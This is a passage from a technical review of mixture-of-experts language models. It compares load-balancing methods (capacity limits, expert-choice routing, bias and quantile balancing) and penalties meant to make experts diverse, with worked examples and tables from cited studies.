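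Adding noise to the router's scores helps experts that score just too low to be selected, but does little for those with much lower scores. Noise adds no balancing gradient, but it sends some tokens to less suitable experts and doesn't guarantee any particular load. Shazeer and colleagues' model used noise and was still badly unbalanced without a penalty.

*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) includes an optional noise with a different distribution, $-\ln(-\ln u)$, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With one expert per token, each expert's probability of being selected then equals its softmax weight. An expert with a weight of 1 per cent processes about 1 per cent of the tokens, so it keeps learning but is still rarely used.

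Capacity limits, such as those in the Switch models, act on the load directly. For $N$ tokens, $n$ experts and $k$ experts per token, *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the cap on each expert's tokens as

$$\left\lceil F\,\frac{kN}{n}\right\rceil,$$

where the capacity factor $F$ is the multiple of an equal share that each expert can take. The layer drops the overflow or sends it to the next-best expert. The cap guarantees a maximum load but no minimum: with a factor of 2, half of the experts can process everything while the rest stay idle. Gradients for the remaining tokens are unchanged, but a dropped token gives no gradient to the expert that had no room for it.

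Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, note that a capacity factor of 2 is common and leaves at least half of the reserved capacity empty. They compared capacity limits with "dropless" routing, which uses software that handles uneven loads without discarding tokens. Dropless routing matched or beat limited routing at every model size, though its advantage faded at 1,024 experts, possibly because fewer tokens overflowed. Capacity limits therefore suit the hardware but somewhat impair learning. Where a limit is necessary, *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) reports that filling the places in order of the tokens' routing scores significantly improves performance, especially with one expert per token.

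### Assigning a whole batch at once

Suppose a layer has two experts, A and B, and selects one for each of four tokens.

| Token | Score for A | Score for B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Ordinary top-1 routing sends all four tokens to expert A. *BASE Layers* (Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the assignment with the highest total score among those that give every expert the same number of tokens. Moving a token from A to B lowers the total score by the difference between their scores for that token, so the best balanced assignment moves tokens 2 and 3, where this difference is smallest. The total score falls from 19 to 16.

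This guarantees equal loads in every batch, without a balancing gradient or any new setting to tune. But some tokens, such as token 3, go to an expert with a lower score. The layer must also consider all the tokens together. Li gives this as one reason the method did not replace top-k routing in models that generate text one token at a time.

In expert-choice routing, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2022, the layer picks the $c$ highest-scoring tokens for each expert instead of picking experts for each token. Setting $c=kN/n$ gives the same total computation as top-k routing. In the example, $c$ is 2, so A gets tokens 1 and 4 and B gets tokens 1 and 2. The loads are equal, and the rule again adds no balancing gradient. But token 1 has two experts and token 3 has none, outcomes that *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* describes as common. Token 3 therefore gives neither expert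 a gradient.

Expert choice has a more serious problem in models that predict text from left to right. If token 4's score for A were 3.5 instead of 5, A would process token 2 in its place. Whether A processes token 2 therefore depends on token 4, which comes later in the text. The model can learn to use this information from the routing to predict the next token. This lowers the training loss but does not help when the model generates text, because the later tokens do not exist yet.

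Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information the routing can carry. Each layer can carry more than

$$k\log_2\frac{n-k}{k}$$

bits per token. With 16 experts and an average of two per token, this is 5.6 bits per layer, or 50 bits over nine layers. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits.

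The formula gives only the capacity for leakage, so Wang and colleagues tested whether a model exploits it. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with expert choice on 100 billion tokens and varied the size of the group from which each expert chose tokens. With groups of 512 tokens, a quarter of a training sequence, the loss fell abnormally, by about 10 per cent. Shuffling tokens across the groups removed the drop, as one would expect if the model had been using nearby future tokens. Groups of 2,048 and 8,192 tokens showed no such drop, but they also contain future tokens, so they could still leak information.

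Diffusion language models refine many positions together, so they do not have to hide later tokens in this way. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* uses expert choice for them. A balanced assignment over a whole batch has the same weakness as expert choice in left-to-right models, because one token's expert depends on the other tokens in the batch.

Fixed hash routing chooses experts using only the token's identity. A predefined function maps each vocabulary entry to certain experts, so there is no router to train and training can't reinforce an expert's early lead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using this method in the model's first few blocks. Hash routing guarantees a stable assignment but not equal loads. If a comma makes up 5 per cent of the text and each token goes to one of 64 experts, the comma's expert gets at least three times an equal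 share. Hash routing also ignores context, so "bank" goes to the same expert whether it means a riverside or a business.

### How the bias rule works

Adding 3 to every score for B also produces the balanced assignment in the example, because ordinary top-1 routing then sends tokens 2 and 3 to B and the others to A. Any number between 2 and 4 would work. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, a suitable bias for each expert reproduces the best balanced assignment of a batch, apart from ties. Once the biases are fixed, the layer can route each token independently of the others.

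Wang and colleagues find the biases by trial and error. After each batch, they compare the number of tokens that expert $i$ processed, $c_i$, with the average, $\bar c$, and change its bias by a fixed step $u$:

$$b_i\leftarrow b_i+u\,\operatorname{sign}(\bar c-c_i)$$

With a step of 0.4 and the same four tokens in every batch, the updates are as follows.

| Updates so far | Bias of A | Bias of B | Tokens to A | Tokens to B |
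|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.4 | +0.4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | +0.8 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | −1.2 | +1.2 | 2 | 2 |

The loads are then equal, so the biases stop changing. With a step of 3, the first update would give B an advantage of 6, so all four tokens would go to B. The next update would cancel that advantage and send them all back to A, and the loads would alternate indefinitely.

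The biases affect only which experts are selected. The original scores still determine the weights that multiply the experts' outputs, so the rule adds no balancing gradient. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule does change gradients indirectly, because a different selection changes which experts receive a gradient and what their mixing weights are. The rule uses only loads from past batches, because using the current text's loads would leak information about future tokens.

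A neglected expert's bias rises by the full step after every batch, however low its gate weight, whereas the Switch loss pushes a score up in proportion to the expert's weight. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) cites a proof by Han and Zhong that this update rule brings every expert within $n-1$ tokens of an equal share if the step is small enough and the scores stay fixed. In training the scores keep changing, and the biases can lag behind. Scores usually lie between 0 and 1 and the usual step is 0.001, so the difference between two biases grows by at most 0.002 per batch, and cancelling a lead of 0.8 takes at least 400 batches.

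Hernanz observed this lag in small language models with 32 experts per layer, four of them active, trained with Muon, an optimiser that most leading open mixture-of-experts models now use. Early in training, the inputs to the first sparse layer's router became similar, so the same experts scored highest for every token. After the learning rate had finished rising, the busiest expert received on average four to seven times an even share, where the maximum possible was eight times. Making the step four times as large removed most of this overload. Subtracting the average input also removed it, but changed the loss by less than 0.003 over the first 3,000 training steps. The overload therefore did little visible harm to learning, though it would slow training if the experts were on separate chips.

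### Setting the biases from the scores

Quantile balancing avoids the fixed step by calculating how large each bias needs to be. Jianlin Su proposed it in 2026 in *MoE World Tour*, a series of essays. For each token, the method adds the current biases to the experts' scores and takes the $(k+1)$-th highest result as the cutoff for selection. It then subtracts each expert's original score from the cutoff, which gives the bias that expert would need to reach it. Each expert should receive a share $k/n$ of the tokens, so its new bias is the $k/n$ quantile of its differences across tokens.

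In the example, before any biases are set, the cutoff is the lower of the two scores. The differences for A are −5, −1, −2 and −4. A should receive two tokens, so its bias must lie between the second- and third-lowest values, −4 and −2. The differences for B are all zero, so its bias stays at zero. A bias of −3 for A then balances the loads in one update, whereas the step of 0.4 took three.

In distributed training, each chip has only part of the batch, and averaging the chips' quantiles does not give the quantile of the whole batch. Neitemeier and colleagues developed an efficient way to compute the exact quantile. They tested it in a 7.5-billion-parameter model with 256 experts, six of them active, trained on 100 billion tokens. The table gives the maximal violation for the worst layer, which is the busiest expert's excess over an equal share, as a fraction of that share. A value of 1 means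 twice an equal share. Bits per byte measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Balancing method | Violation, whole batch | Violation, one micro-batch | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles averaged over chips | 0.92 | 5.96 | 0.678 |
| Exact quantiles | 0.74 | 5.38 | 0.657 |
| Exact quantiles and a penalty | 0.71 | 4.71 | 0.685 |
| Exact quantiles and load-error injection | 0.60 | 3.49 | 0.676 |

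Even with exact quantiles, the busiest expert in a micro-batch had more than six times its share, because each expert has one bias for the whole batch, which cannot adapt to the text on a particular chip. Load-error injection corrects this by adding each expert's local excess load to the gradient of its scores, so balancing no longer leaves the gradient unchanged. Injection improved local balance most, but exact quantiles alone gave the best predictions. After 500 billion tokens, a version with injection had slightly higher average accuracy, 48.6 against 48.3 per cent. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences in quality are uncertain, but the improvement in balance is clear.

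### Do biases work better than a penalty?

Wang and colleagues compared the fixed-step bias rule with a penalty, using models of two sizes that had 64 experts per layer, six of them active. They trained the smaller model on 100 billion tokens and the larger on 200 billion.

| Parameters | Balancing method | Perplexity | Maximal violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Penalty | 9.56 | 0.72 |
| 1 billion | Biases | 9.50 | 0.04 |
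| 3 billion | Penalty | 7.97 | 0.52 |
| 3 billion | Biases | 7.92 | 0.04 |

The gain in balance is large, but the gain in perplexity is small. These models scored each expert separately with a sigmoid function. In a further test with a softmax gate and the penalty coefficient that gave the lowest perplexity, the gap shrank, with a perplexity of 9.604 for the penalty and 9.599 for the biases. The comparison also changes the scope of balancing as well as the method, because Wang and colleagues define the penalty for each sequence, whereas the biases respond to the whole batch. Qiu and colleagues later improved perplexity by about 0.1 just by balancing over more sequences, so the difference in scope alone could account for the biases' advantage.

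With a step of 0.0001, the biases adapted too slowly early in training, and with a step of 0.01 they fluctuated later. Making the step proportional to the load error improved balance slightly, reducing violations from 0.044 to between 0.028 and 0.040, but did not improve perplexity.

Li and colleagues tested a much wider range of models in *Slicing and Dicing*, which covers over 2,000 training runs. They tried every combination of two penalty coefficients (0.01 and 0.0001) and two bias steps (0 and 0.001). The models had between about 10 million and 300 million active parameters and up to 1,024 experts per layer, and trained on roughly 20 tokens per active parameter. With up to 128 experts, no combination was clearly best. With more than 128, the bias rule made predictions worse, and the load imbalance grew sharply with the number of experts.

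They suspect that a step of 0.001 is too coarse for so many experts. The arithmetic supports this if the routing probabilities sum to one, as softmax weights do. With 1,024 experts, the average probability is then also about 0.001, so a single update can move an expert past many others in the ranking. Sigmoid scores do not shrink this way as experts are added.

The main text of *Slicing and Dicing* gives the weak penalty without biases as the worst setting, but the figure captions give the strong penalty with biases. Every run included some penalty, so the study does not test the bias rule alone. It does show that the rule's step cannot simply be carried over from one design to another, and that most reasonable settings gave similar predictions at moderate expert counts.

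Teng and colleagues found that biases did clearly worse than standard training, which used a balancing penalty. They trained two sizes of the open FLAME-MoE design, with 746 million and 10.3 billion parameters, on 33.5 and 67 billion tokens. The scores below are averages over seven language tasks.

| Training method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 54.0 | 66.3 |
| Biases | 50.6 to 50.8 | 64.3 |
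| Penalty and robust training | 54.4 to 55.2 | 67.2 to 67.7 |

They suggest that small batches may have made the biases less effective in the smaller model. The larger model's run with biases used a larger batch and was tuned separately, but its step size was 0.01, which had caused fluctuations in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

Teng and colleagues' own method starts from the observation that balanced traffic does not make every expert competent. It estimates how much of the loss is due to each expert and gives more weight in training to experts with a high value:

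$$A_i=\frac1N\sum_{t:\,i\text{ selected}} g_i(h_t)\,\|E_i(h_t)\|\,C_t,\qquad \text{loss}=\sum_i\mu_iA_i$$

Here $C_t$ is the loss on token $t$, $\|E_i(h_t)\|$ is the size of the expert's output, and the weights $\mu_i$ are the softmax of $\mu_i+\eta\bar A_i$, where $\bar A_i$ is a running average of $A_i$ and $\eta$ is a small constant. The model applies the method separately in each sparse layer. The method cannot replace balancing, because an unused expert has an $A_i$ of zero. Without the penalty, the smaller model scored 54.5 instead of 55.2.

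To test whether the other experts had improved, Teng and colleagues replaced each token's chosen experts with experts from the middle of the gate's ranking. This raised the loss from 3.19 to 7.25 with standard training and from 3.18 to 7.07 with robust training, so the increase was 4.3 per cent smaller with robust training. The experts had become slightly more interchangeable, but using the mid-ranked ones still more than doubled the loss.

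It is also unclear why the scores improved. At the best setting for the smaller model, an $\eta$ of 0.001, a difference of 1 between two experts' running averages changes their relative weights by only about 0.1 per cent, so the weights are nearly equal unless the $A_i$ values are very far apart. When Teng and colleagues left the output sizes out of the formula, the average score over five tasks was 61.1 to 61.4, close to the 61.0 of standard training. With output sizes included and the same values of $\eta$, it was 61.8 to 62.6. Much of the gain may therefore come from emphasising tokens for which the experts produce large outputs, rather than from helping weaker experts.

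### What recent open-weight models use

Hernanz surveyed the technical reports of recent models, and the reports for *DeepSeek-V4* and *Youtu-VL 2.0* give further details.

| Model | Balancing method |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Fixed-step biases, a small penalty per sequence, and hash routing in the first layers |
| GLM-5.3 | Fixed-step biases and a penalty |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Fixed-step biases and a penalty |
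| MiMo-V2.6 | Biases |
| Kimi K3 | Biases from quantiles |
| Youtu-VL 2.0 | Biases from quantiles, separately for text and images |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Penalty |

Biases are now common, but several models also keep a penalty. DeepSeek-V3 already combined the two, and *DeepSeek-V4* explains that its slight penalty prevents extreme imbalance within individual sequences. Kimi K3's developers found that biases updated by a fixed step adapt slowly or oscillate, which matters more with 896 experts. They treat hardware efficiency as a separate problem and describe a method of distributing computation evenly across chips, in addition to quantile balancing.

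Combining biases with a penalty does not always keep every layer balanced. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, the busiest expert in the first sparse layer received 4.8 times its share early in training and about 12 times after 12 trillion tokens, while the ratio in the typical layer stayed near 1.2. Its developers linked the imbalance to unstable training. Load can also become unbalanced after pretraining. One expert in MiMo-V2.6 reached 16 times its share during reinforcement learning, so the developers froze the router.

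## Do penalties on similarity make experts different?

A diversity penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows as experts become more alike. Some penalties compare the experts' weights, and others compare their outputs. A related group acts on the gate so that different experts receive different inputs. Experts that differ in one of these respects can still be identical in another. In tests so far, penalising similar weights has achieved little, and the other two approaches have given mixed results that depend partly on the stage of training.

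### Penalties on weights

The simplest penalty treats each expert's weight matrix $W_i$ as one long list of numbers and compares the directions of these lists:

$$L_{\text{weight}}=\sum_{i<j}\left(\frac{\langle W_i,W_j\rangle}{\|W_i\|\,\|W_j\|}\right)^2$$

The product $\langle W_i,W_j\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so the fraction is a cosine. The penalty is zero when all the weight matrices are orthogonal (at right angles to each other).

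Orthogonal weights do not guarantee different outputs. Suppose two experts each have two hidden units and add up the units' activations. In one expert, the first unit reads the input $x_1$ and the second reads $x_2$. The other expert has the same units in the opposite order:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The two matrices have no non-zero entries in the same position, so the penalty is zero. Yet for every input, both experts output $a(x_1)+a(x_2)$, where $a$ is the activation function.

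Kim (2026), in *Geometric Regularization in MoEs*, tested this penalty without a balancing penalty in a language model with 130 million parameters and eight experts per layer, two of them active. The table gives the mean squared cosine between the experts' weights and between the outputs of the two active experts.

| Penalty coefficient | Overlap of weights | Overlap of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00054 | 0.572 |
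| 0.001 | 0.00075 | 0.581 |
| 0.01 | 0.00116 | 0.577 |
| 0.1 | 0.00204 | 0.593 |
| 0.2 | 0.00278 | 0.564 |

The penalty was meant to reduce the overlap of the weights, but the overlap rose by 114 per cent at a coefficient of 0.01 and was five times its original value at 0.2. Even then it was tiny, equivalent to an angle of 87 degrees, whereas the overlap of the outputs corresponds to about 41 degrees. The weights were almost orthogonal before Kim added the penalty, so there was little overlap to remove. At the original overlap, a coefficient of 0.01 adds only about 0.00015 to the loss for each layer. Kim suggests that the penalty interferes with normal training, but it is unclear how such a small term would increase the overlap.

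The effect on prediction was also unclear. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, average perplexity over five runs on a set of simple stories rose from 5.94 to 6.00, and the spread between runs rose from 0.08 to 0.32. Average perplexity fell from 3.76 to 3.73 over three runs on Wikipedia text, and from 6.17 to 5.74 on a small news corpus, where runs varied by about 1.

Kim also found no significant correlation between the two kinds of overlap. With only seven penalty strengths, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.86 to 0.59, so the data do not rule out a strong relationship. The example with swapped units is a better reason not to rely on such a relationship.

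### Penalties on outputs

An output penalty compares what the experts produce for the same input. *Collaboration through Diversity and Specialization via Orthogonality for Improved LoRA-based MoE* (2026) uses the average squared cosine, which for a single layer is

$$L_{\text{output}}(x)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos^2\big(E_i(x),E_j(x)\big).$$

Its experts are small trainable corrections to an existing model's weights, a technique known as LoRA.

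Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, penalise the projection of one selected expert's output onto another's:

$$L_{\text{proj}}(x)=\sum_{i\neq j}\left\|\frac{\langle E_i(x),E_j(x)\rangle}{\|E_j(x)\|^2+\epsilon}\,E_j(x)\right\|^2\approx\sum_{i\neq j}\|E_i(x)\|^2\cos^2\big(E_i(x),E_j(x)\big)$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Unlike the cosine, this penalty also depends on the size of the outputs. Halving every output cuts the penalty to about a quarter without making the experts any more different.

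In *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, Hu, Cao and colleagues compare the selected experts one step earlier, at the internal activations $z_i$ that each expert's last weight matrix $V_i$ turns into an output. The gradient for $V_i$ on one token is $g_i\,(\nabla_y C)\,z_i^{\top}$, where $g_i$ is the gate weight and $\nabla_y C$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. All the selected experts share $\nabla_y C$, so the cosine between two experts' gradients equals the cosine between their activations. Orthogonal activations therefore give orthogonal updates to these matrices, but not necessarily different outputs. In the example with swapped units, if $a(0)=0$, the input $(1,0)$ produces orthogonal activations and identical outputs.

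Another approach measures the volume that the experts' outputs span. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ST-ExpertNet*, forecast taxi and bicycle traffic across a city and add the term

$$L_{\text{volume}}=-\det(V^{\top}V),$$

where each column of $V$ is one expert's gated output, scaled to length one and multiplied by the expert's average gate weight. For two experts, the determinant is $\bar p_1^{\,2}\,\bar p_2^{\,2}\,(1-\cos^2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the outputs. If the average weights add up to one, the determinant reaches its maximum of 0.0625 with equal weights and orthogonal outputs. It falls to 0.0081 if the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and to 0.0225 if the weights are equal but the cosine is 0.8. The term therefore rewards balanced use as well as diversity. With more experts, it is zero whenever one column is a weighted sum of the others.

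Wang and colleagues ran a statistical test for differences between each pair of ten experts. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, every pair had a p-value below 0.05, much lower than without the penalty. The test does not measure how large the differences are. The penalty's effect on accuracy is also hard to isolate, because their ablation removed the model's gates rather than the penalty.

### Rewarding disagreement

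Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Mixture Of Experts with Category Hierarchy Soft Constraint*, rank products for the online retailer JD by the probability that a shopper will buy them. Their model has ten experts and runs four for each example. During training it also draws an inactive expert at random and subtracts the following reward from the loss:

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in A}\sum_{j\in D}\big(\sigma(E_i(x))-\sigma(E_j(x))\big)^2$$

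Here $A$ is the set of active experts, $D$ is the set of randomly drawn ones, and $\sigma$ converts an expert's output into a probability. The reward gives an inactive expert a gradient, which ordinary top-k training does not, but that gradient does not depend on the correct answer. If the active experts rightly predict 0.9, the reward is largest when the drawn expert predicts 0. That expert will then predict poorly if the gate later selects it for a similar search.

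The table gives the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one. The category constraint encourages related product categories to share experts.

| Model | JD searches | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.8131 | 0.7031 |
| Mixture | 0.8175 | 0.7096 |
| Mixture with disagreement reward | 0.8178 | 0.7314 |
| Mixture with category constraint | 0.8194 | 0.7327 |
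| Mixture with both | 0.8212 | 0.7402 |

The disagreement reward alone raised the AUC substantially on the Amazon data but by only 0.0003 on the JD data. In a separate test of different coefficients, neighbouring settings sometimes differed by 0.005, far more than the JD gain. A strong reward, with a coefficient of 0.1, removed nearly all of the JD model's gain over the plain mixture. At that coefficient, the model never scored above 0.8177, whatever the strength of the category constraint.

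Output penalties can do similar harm. Suppose the right output for an input is the vector $(1,0)$. Two experts that both produce it get the highest possible cosine penalty. If they instead output $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, they are orthogonal and the penalty is zero. With equal gate weights their blend is still right, but each expert alone has a squared error of 1, and if the weights change to 0.7 and 0.3, the blend becomes $(1,0.4)$. The blended objective allows cancelling errors like these, while the likelihood rules them out. Disagreement between experts is more useful when one input has several right answers.

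All these penalties also push experts apart least when the experts are most alike. The gradient of the squared cosine with respect to the angle is proportional to $\sin 2\theta$, which is zero for identical outputs. At an angle of one degree, the push is only 3.5 per cent of its maximum. The determinant and the disagreement reward also have zero gradient for identical outputs. A diversity penalty therefore cannot free exact copies from the symmetric trap, and it separates near-copies only slowly.

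### Penalties on the gate

Guo and colleagues combine their output penalty with a reward for gate weights that vary from token to token. Averaged over tokens and without its coefficient, the reward is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\operatorname{Var}(p_i)=\frac1n\left(\operatorname{mean}_x\sum_i p_i(x)^2-\sum_i\bar p_i^{\,2}\right).$$

The first term in the brackets measures how concentrated the weights are for individual tokens, and the second measures how concentrated they are overall. The difference is a counterpart of $H_u-H_s$. It is 0.5 for a gate that sends half of the tokens entirely to one expert and the other half entirely to another, and zero for any gate that ignores its input.

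Other methods act on the router's learned vector for each expert. One penalty is the sum of the squared cosines between these vectors. But adding the same vector to all of them changes the cosines without changing the softmax weights. For example, adding $(0,10)$ to the router vectors $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ changes their cosine from −1 to 0.98, yet the router makes the same choices.

Balancing methods can also change how similar the router vectors are. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) finds that router vectors become much more alike in a model trained with the Switch loss and the router z-loss than in one balanced by biases. It attributes this to the Switch loss, which gives every router vector a gradient on every token. The z-loss may also have contributed, because it pushes all of a token's scores the same way, whereas the score changes from the Switch loss add up to zero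 for each token.

*Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adds a loss that ties each router vector to what its expert does. The method treats each router vector as a stand-in for the tokens that its expert receives, perturbs it slightly, and runs it through the experts. One condition is that each expert must respond more strongly to its own stand-in than to any other expert's. Ignoring the perturbations, two identical experts cannot both meet this condition, because both would respond more strongly to the same stand-in. For $n$ experts, the method needs $n^2$ activations, or 4,096 with 64 experts, regardless of the batch size. Lv and colleagues report that it was effective in pretraining language models of 3 to 15 billion parameters.

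Hu and colleagues add a coupling loss that is meant to make tokens follow consistent paths through the layers. For a token $x$, it multiplies each expert's gate weight in one layer by the $k$ highest weights in the next:

$$L_{\text{couple}}(x)=-\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in\text{top-}k}p_i^{(\ell)}(x)\,p_j^{(\ell+1)}(x)$$

The weights $p_i^{(\ell)}$ add up to one, so the formula simplifies to

$$L_{\text{couple}}(x)=-\sum_{\ell}\sum_{j\in\text{top-}k}p_j^{(\ell+1)}(x).$$

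As written, the loss only rewards each router after the first for concentrating its weight on its top $k$ experts, and does not depend on which experts follow each other. The implementation may do more, because Hu and colleagues also mention storing a table of transitions between experts.

### Equalising the overlap between experts' tokens

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Function Over Form*, compare the lists of tokens that experts process. Let $F_i$ be a list with a 1 for every token that expert $i$ receives and a 0 for every other token. Their loss, before they adapt it for gradient descent, is

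$$L_{\text{dist}}=\sum_{i\neq j}\|F_i-F_j\|_1^2,\qquad \|F_i-F_j\|_1=c_i+c_j-2c_{ij},$$

where $c_i$ is the number of tokens that expert $i$ processes and $c_{ij}$ is the number it shares with expert $j$. It may seem odd to minimise the distances between experts, but their total is fixed because every token goes to exactly $k$ experts. Minimising the sum of squares therefore makes the distances equal.

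The penalty is lowest when every expert processes the same number of tokens and every pair of experts shares the same number. With $k=1$, no experts share tokens, so the penalty only balances load. With a larger $k$, it also discourages the layer from repeatedly selecting the same experts together. But random routing meets both conditions on average, so any meaningful specialisation must come from the prediction loss.

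### Can experts be both balanced and specialised?

Hu and colleagues prove that balance and specialisation are compatible, assuming that each token goes to one expert. They project the token vectors onto a line, sort them, and cut the line into $n$ sections with equal numbers of tokens. Each expert gets one section, so the experts have separate regions of the input space and equal loads. But with one expert per token, no two experts share a token, so the paper's similarity penalty is always zero and the proof does not test it.

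A second proof shows that the coupling loss can reach its minimum when all experts are used equally. Its construction assigns experts to tokens in rotation, regardless of content. This routing is balanced and decisive but does not encourage specialisation.

Measurements during training are better evidence of whether the penalties conflict. Hu and colleagues found that adding their losses barely changed the balancing loss. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V2-Lite with the balancing penalty, the busiest expert's excess load settled at 2.48 times an equal share, with or without their diversity terms. Without any of the penalties, it was 6.14 times an equal share.

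### The conflicting results

The studies differ in the models, the training and the baselines they use.

| Study | Models | Training | Main baseline | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Three with about 16 billion parameters | LoRA fine-tuning | Balancing penalty | Averages of several measurements |
| Kim | 130 million parameters | From scratch | No penalty | 3 to 5 runs |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.4, 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, plus existing models | From scratch and fine-tuning | Balancing penalty or biases | 3 runs at 1.1 billion |
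| He and colleagues | 4.8 and 30 billion parameters | From scratch | Balancing penalties and biases | None reported |

Guo and colleagues report the largest gains. They fine-tuned three models separately on each of 11 benchmarks, using 6,000 examples and about 550 steps each time. Their method scored highest in 29 of the 33 comparisons. Compared with the standard balancing penalty, it raised the average score from 24.8 to 32.9 on DeepSeek-MoE-16B, from 34.5 to 39.5 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and from 44.3 to 48.7 on Moonlight-16B-A3B.

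These are relative gains of 33, 15 and 10 per cent. None of them matches the paper's headline figure of up to 23.79 per cent, and some single tasks improved by much more. The gains fall to 15, 9 and 8 per cent when measured against the baseline with the best average for each model. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, DeepSeek-MoE-16B scored 15.7 with the standard penalty, 30.1 with the ST-MoE training method and 35.0 with the new losses.

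He and colleagues report much smaller improvements in pretraining. With a balancing penalty calculated across the whole batch, perplexity was 8.460 in the smaller model and 6.099 in the larger one. Their loss, also calculated across the whole batch, reduced these figures to 8.443 and 6.086, about 0.2 per cent in each case. Without repeated runs, it is uncertain whether these reductions exceed random variation.

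### What explains the differences?

The stage of training explains part of the conflict. Hu and colleagues tested both their own losses and those of Guo and colleagues in pretraining and fine-tuning. The fine-tuning scores in the table are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Test | Balancing only | With Guo and colleagues' losses | With Hu and colleagues' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 0.4 billion parameters (perplexity) | 14.01 | 14.27 | 13.75 |
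| Pretraining, 1.1 billion (perplexity) | 12.50 | 12.71 | 12.27 |
| Pretraining, 7 billion (perplexity) | 9.68 | 9.84 | 9.48 |
| Fine-tuning, DeepSeek-MoE-16B (score) | 34.8 | 35.7 | 38.7 |
| Fine-tuning, DeepSeek-V2-Lite (score) | 40.6 | 41.4 | 45.2 |
| Fine-tuning, Ling-mini-2.0 (score) | 63.4 | 64.9 | 67.2 |

Guo and colleagues' losses made pretraining worse at every size but slightly improved fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues suggest that rewarding varied gate scores makes a router commit too early, which would do more harm in pretraining, when the experts have barely begun to differ. Fine-tuning starts from trained experts and often uses a narrow range of text, so forcing the model to use them evenly can be harmful. In Guo and colleagues' ablation, removing the balancing penalty improved the scores even without a diversity term, so some of their method's gain may come from offsetting the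 harm done by balancing.

Training stage does not explain why the fine-tuning gains differ so much between the two studies. On GSM8K, Guo and colleagues' losses raised DeepSeek-MoE-16B's score by 19.3 points in their own study but by only 2.4 points in Hu and colleagues' study. On HumanEval, a programming test, the losses raised the score by 11.8 points in the first study and lowered it by 1.2 in the second. Different fine-tuning data and settings could be responsible. Hu and colleagues were also testing the losses as a rival to their own method. Their margins of error match the uncertainty from the number of test questions, not the variation between training runs.

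Another difficulty is that these methods combine penalties on the experts with penalties on the gate. Hu and colleagues separated the two in their 1.1-billion-parameter model.

| Added to the balancing penalty | Perplexity without z-loss | Perplexity with z-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.50 | 12.33 |
| Similarity penalty | 12.44 | 12.27 |
| Coupling loss | 12.33 | 12.21 |
| Both | 12.27 | 12.17 |

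The similarity penalty lowered perplexity by 0.06, about a quarter of the combined gain without z-loss. The coupling loss, which as written only sharpens the gate, and the z-loss each reduced it by nearly three times as much. Perplexity varied by 0.01 to 0.02 across repeated runs of the main configurations, so the similarity penalty's effect is probably real in this model. In a version with a shared expert, bias-based balancing and z-loss, the penalty lowered perplexity by 0.02, which could be due to chance.

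Model size is a less likely explanation. Hu and colleagues' combined losses reduced perplexity by about 2 per cent at all three model sizes tested, and He and colleagues' loss gave similar improvements at both of the sizes they tested. The number of experts may matter more. In a 2-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues' loss did slightly worse than biases with 32 experts but better with 64 and 128. Kim's null result comes from a model with only eight experts per layer, but Kim's penalty also acted on the weights, so the study cannot separate the effect of having few experts from that of penalising the weights.

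He and colleagues also measured whether the experts became different. They ran the same tokens through every expert and scored the similarity of the experts' internal activations from 0 to 1. The score ignores the order of the hidden units, so the swapped-unit experts would score 1. The table gives the average similarity in two layers of the 4.8-billion-parameter model and the model's average score on six benchmarks.

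| Method | Similarity, layer 4 | Similarity, layer 8 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biases | 0.263 | 0.115 | 24.6 |
| Balancing penalty over the whole batch | 0.089 | 0.077 | 24.3 |
| Orthogonal router vectors | 0.084 | 0.084 | 23.1 |
| He and colleagues' loss over the whole batch | 0.086 | 0.071 | 25.6 |

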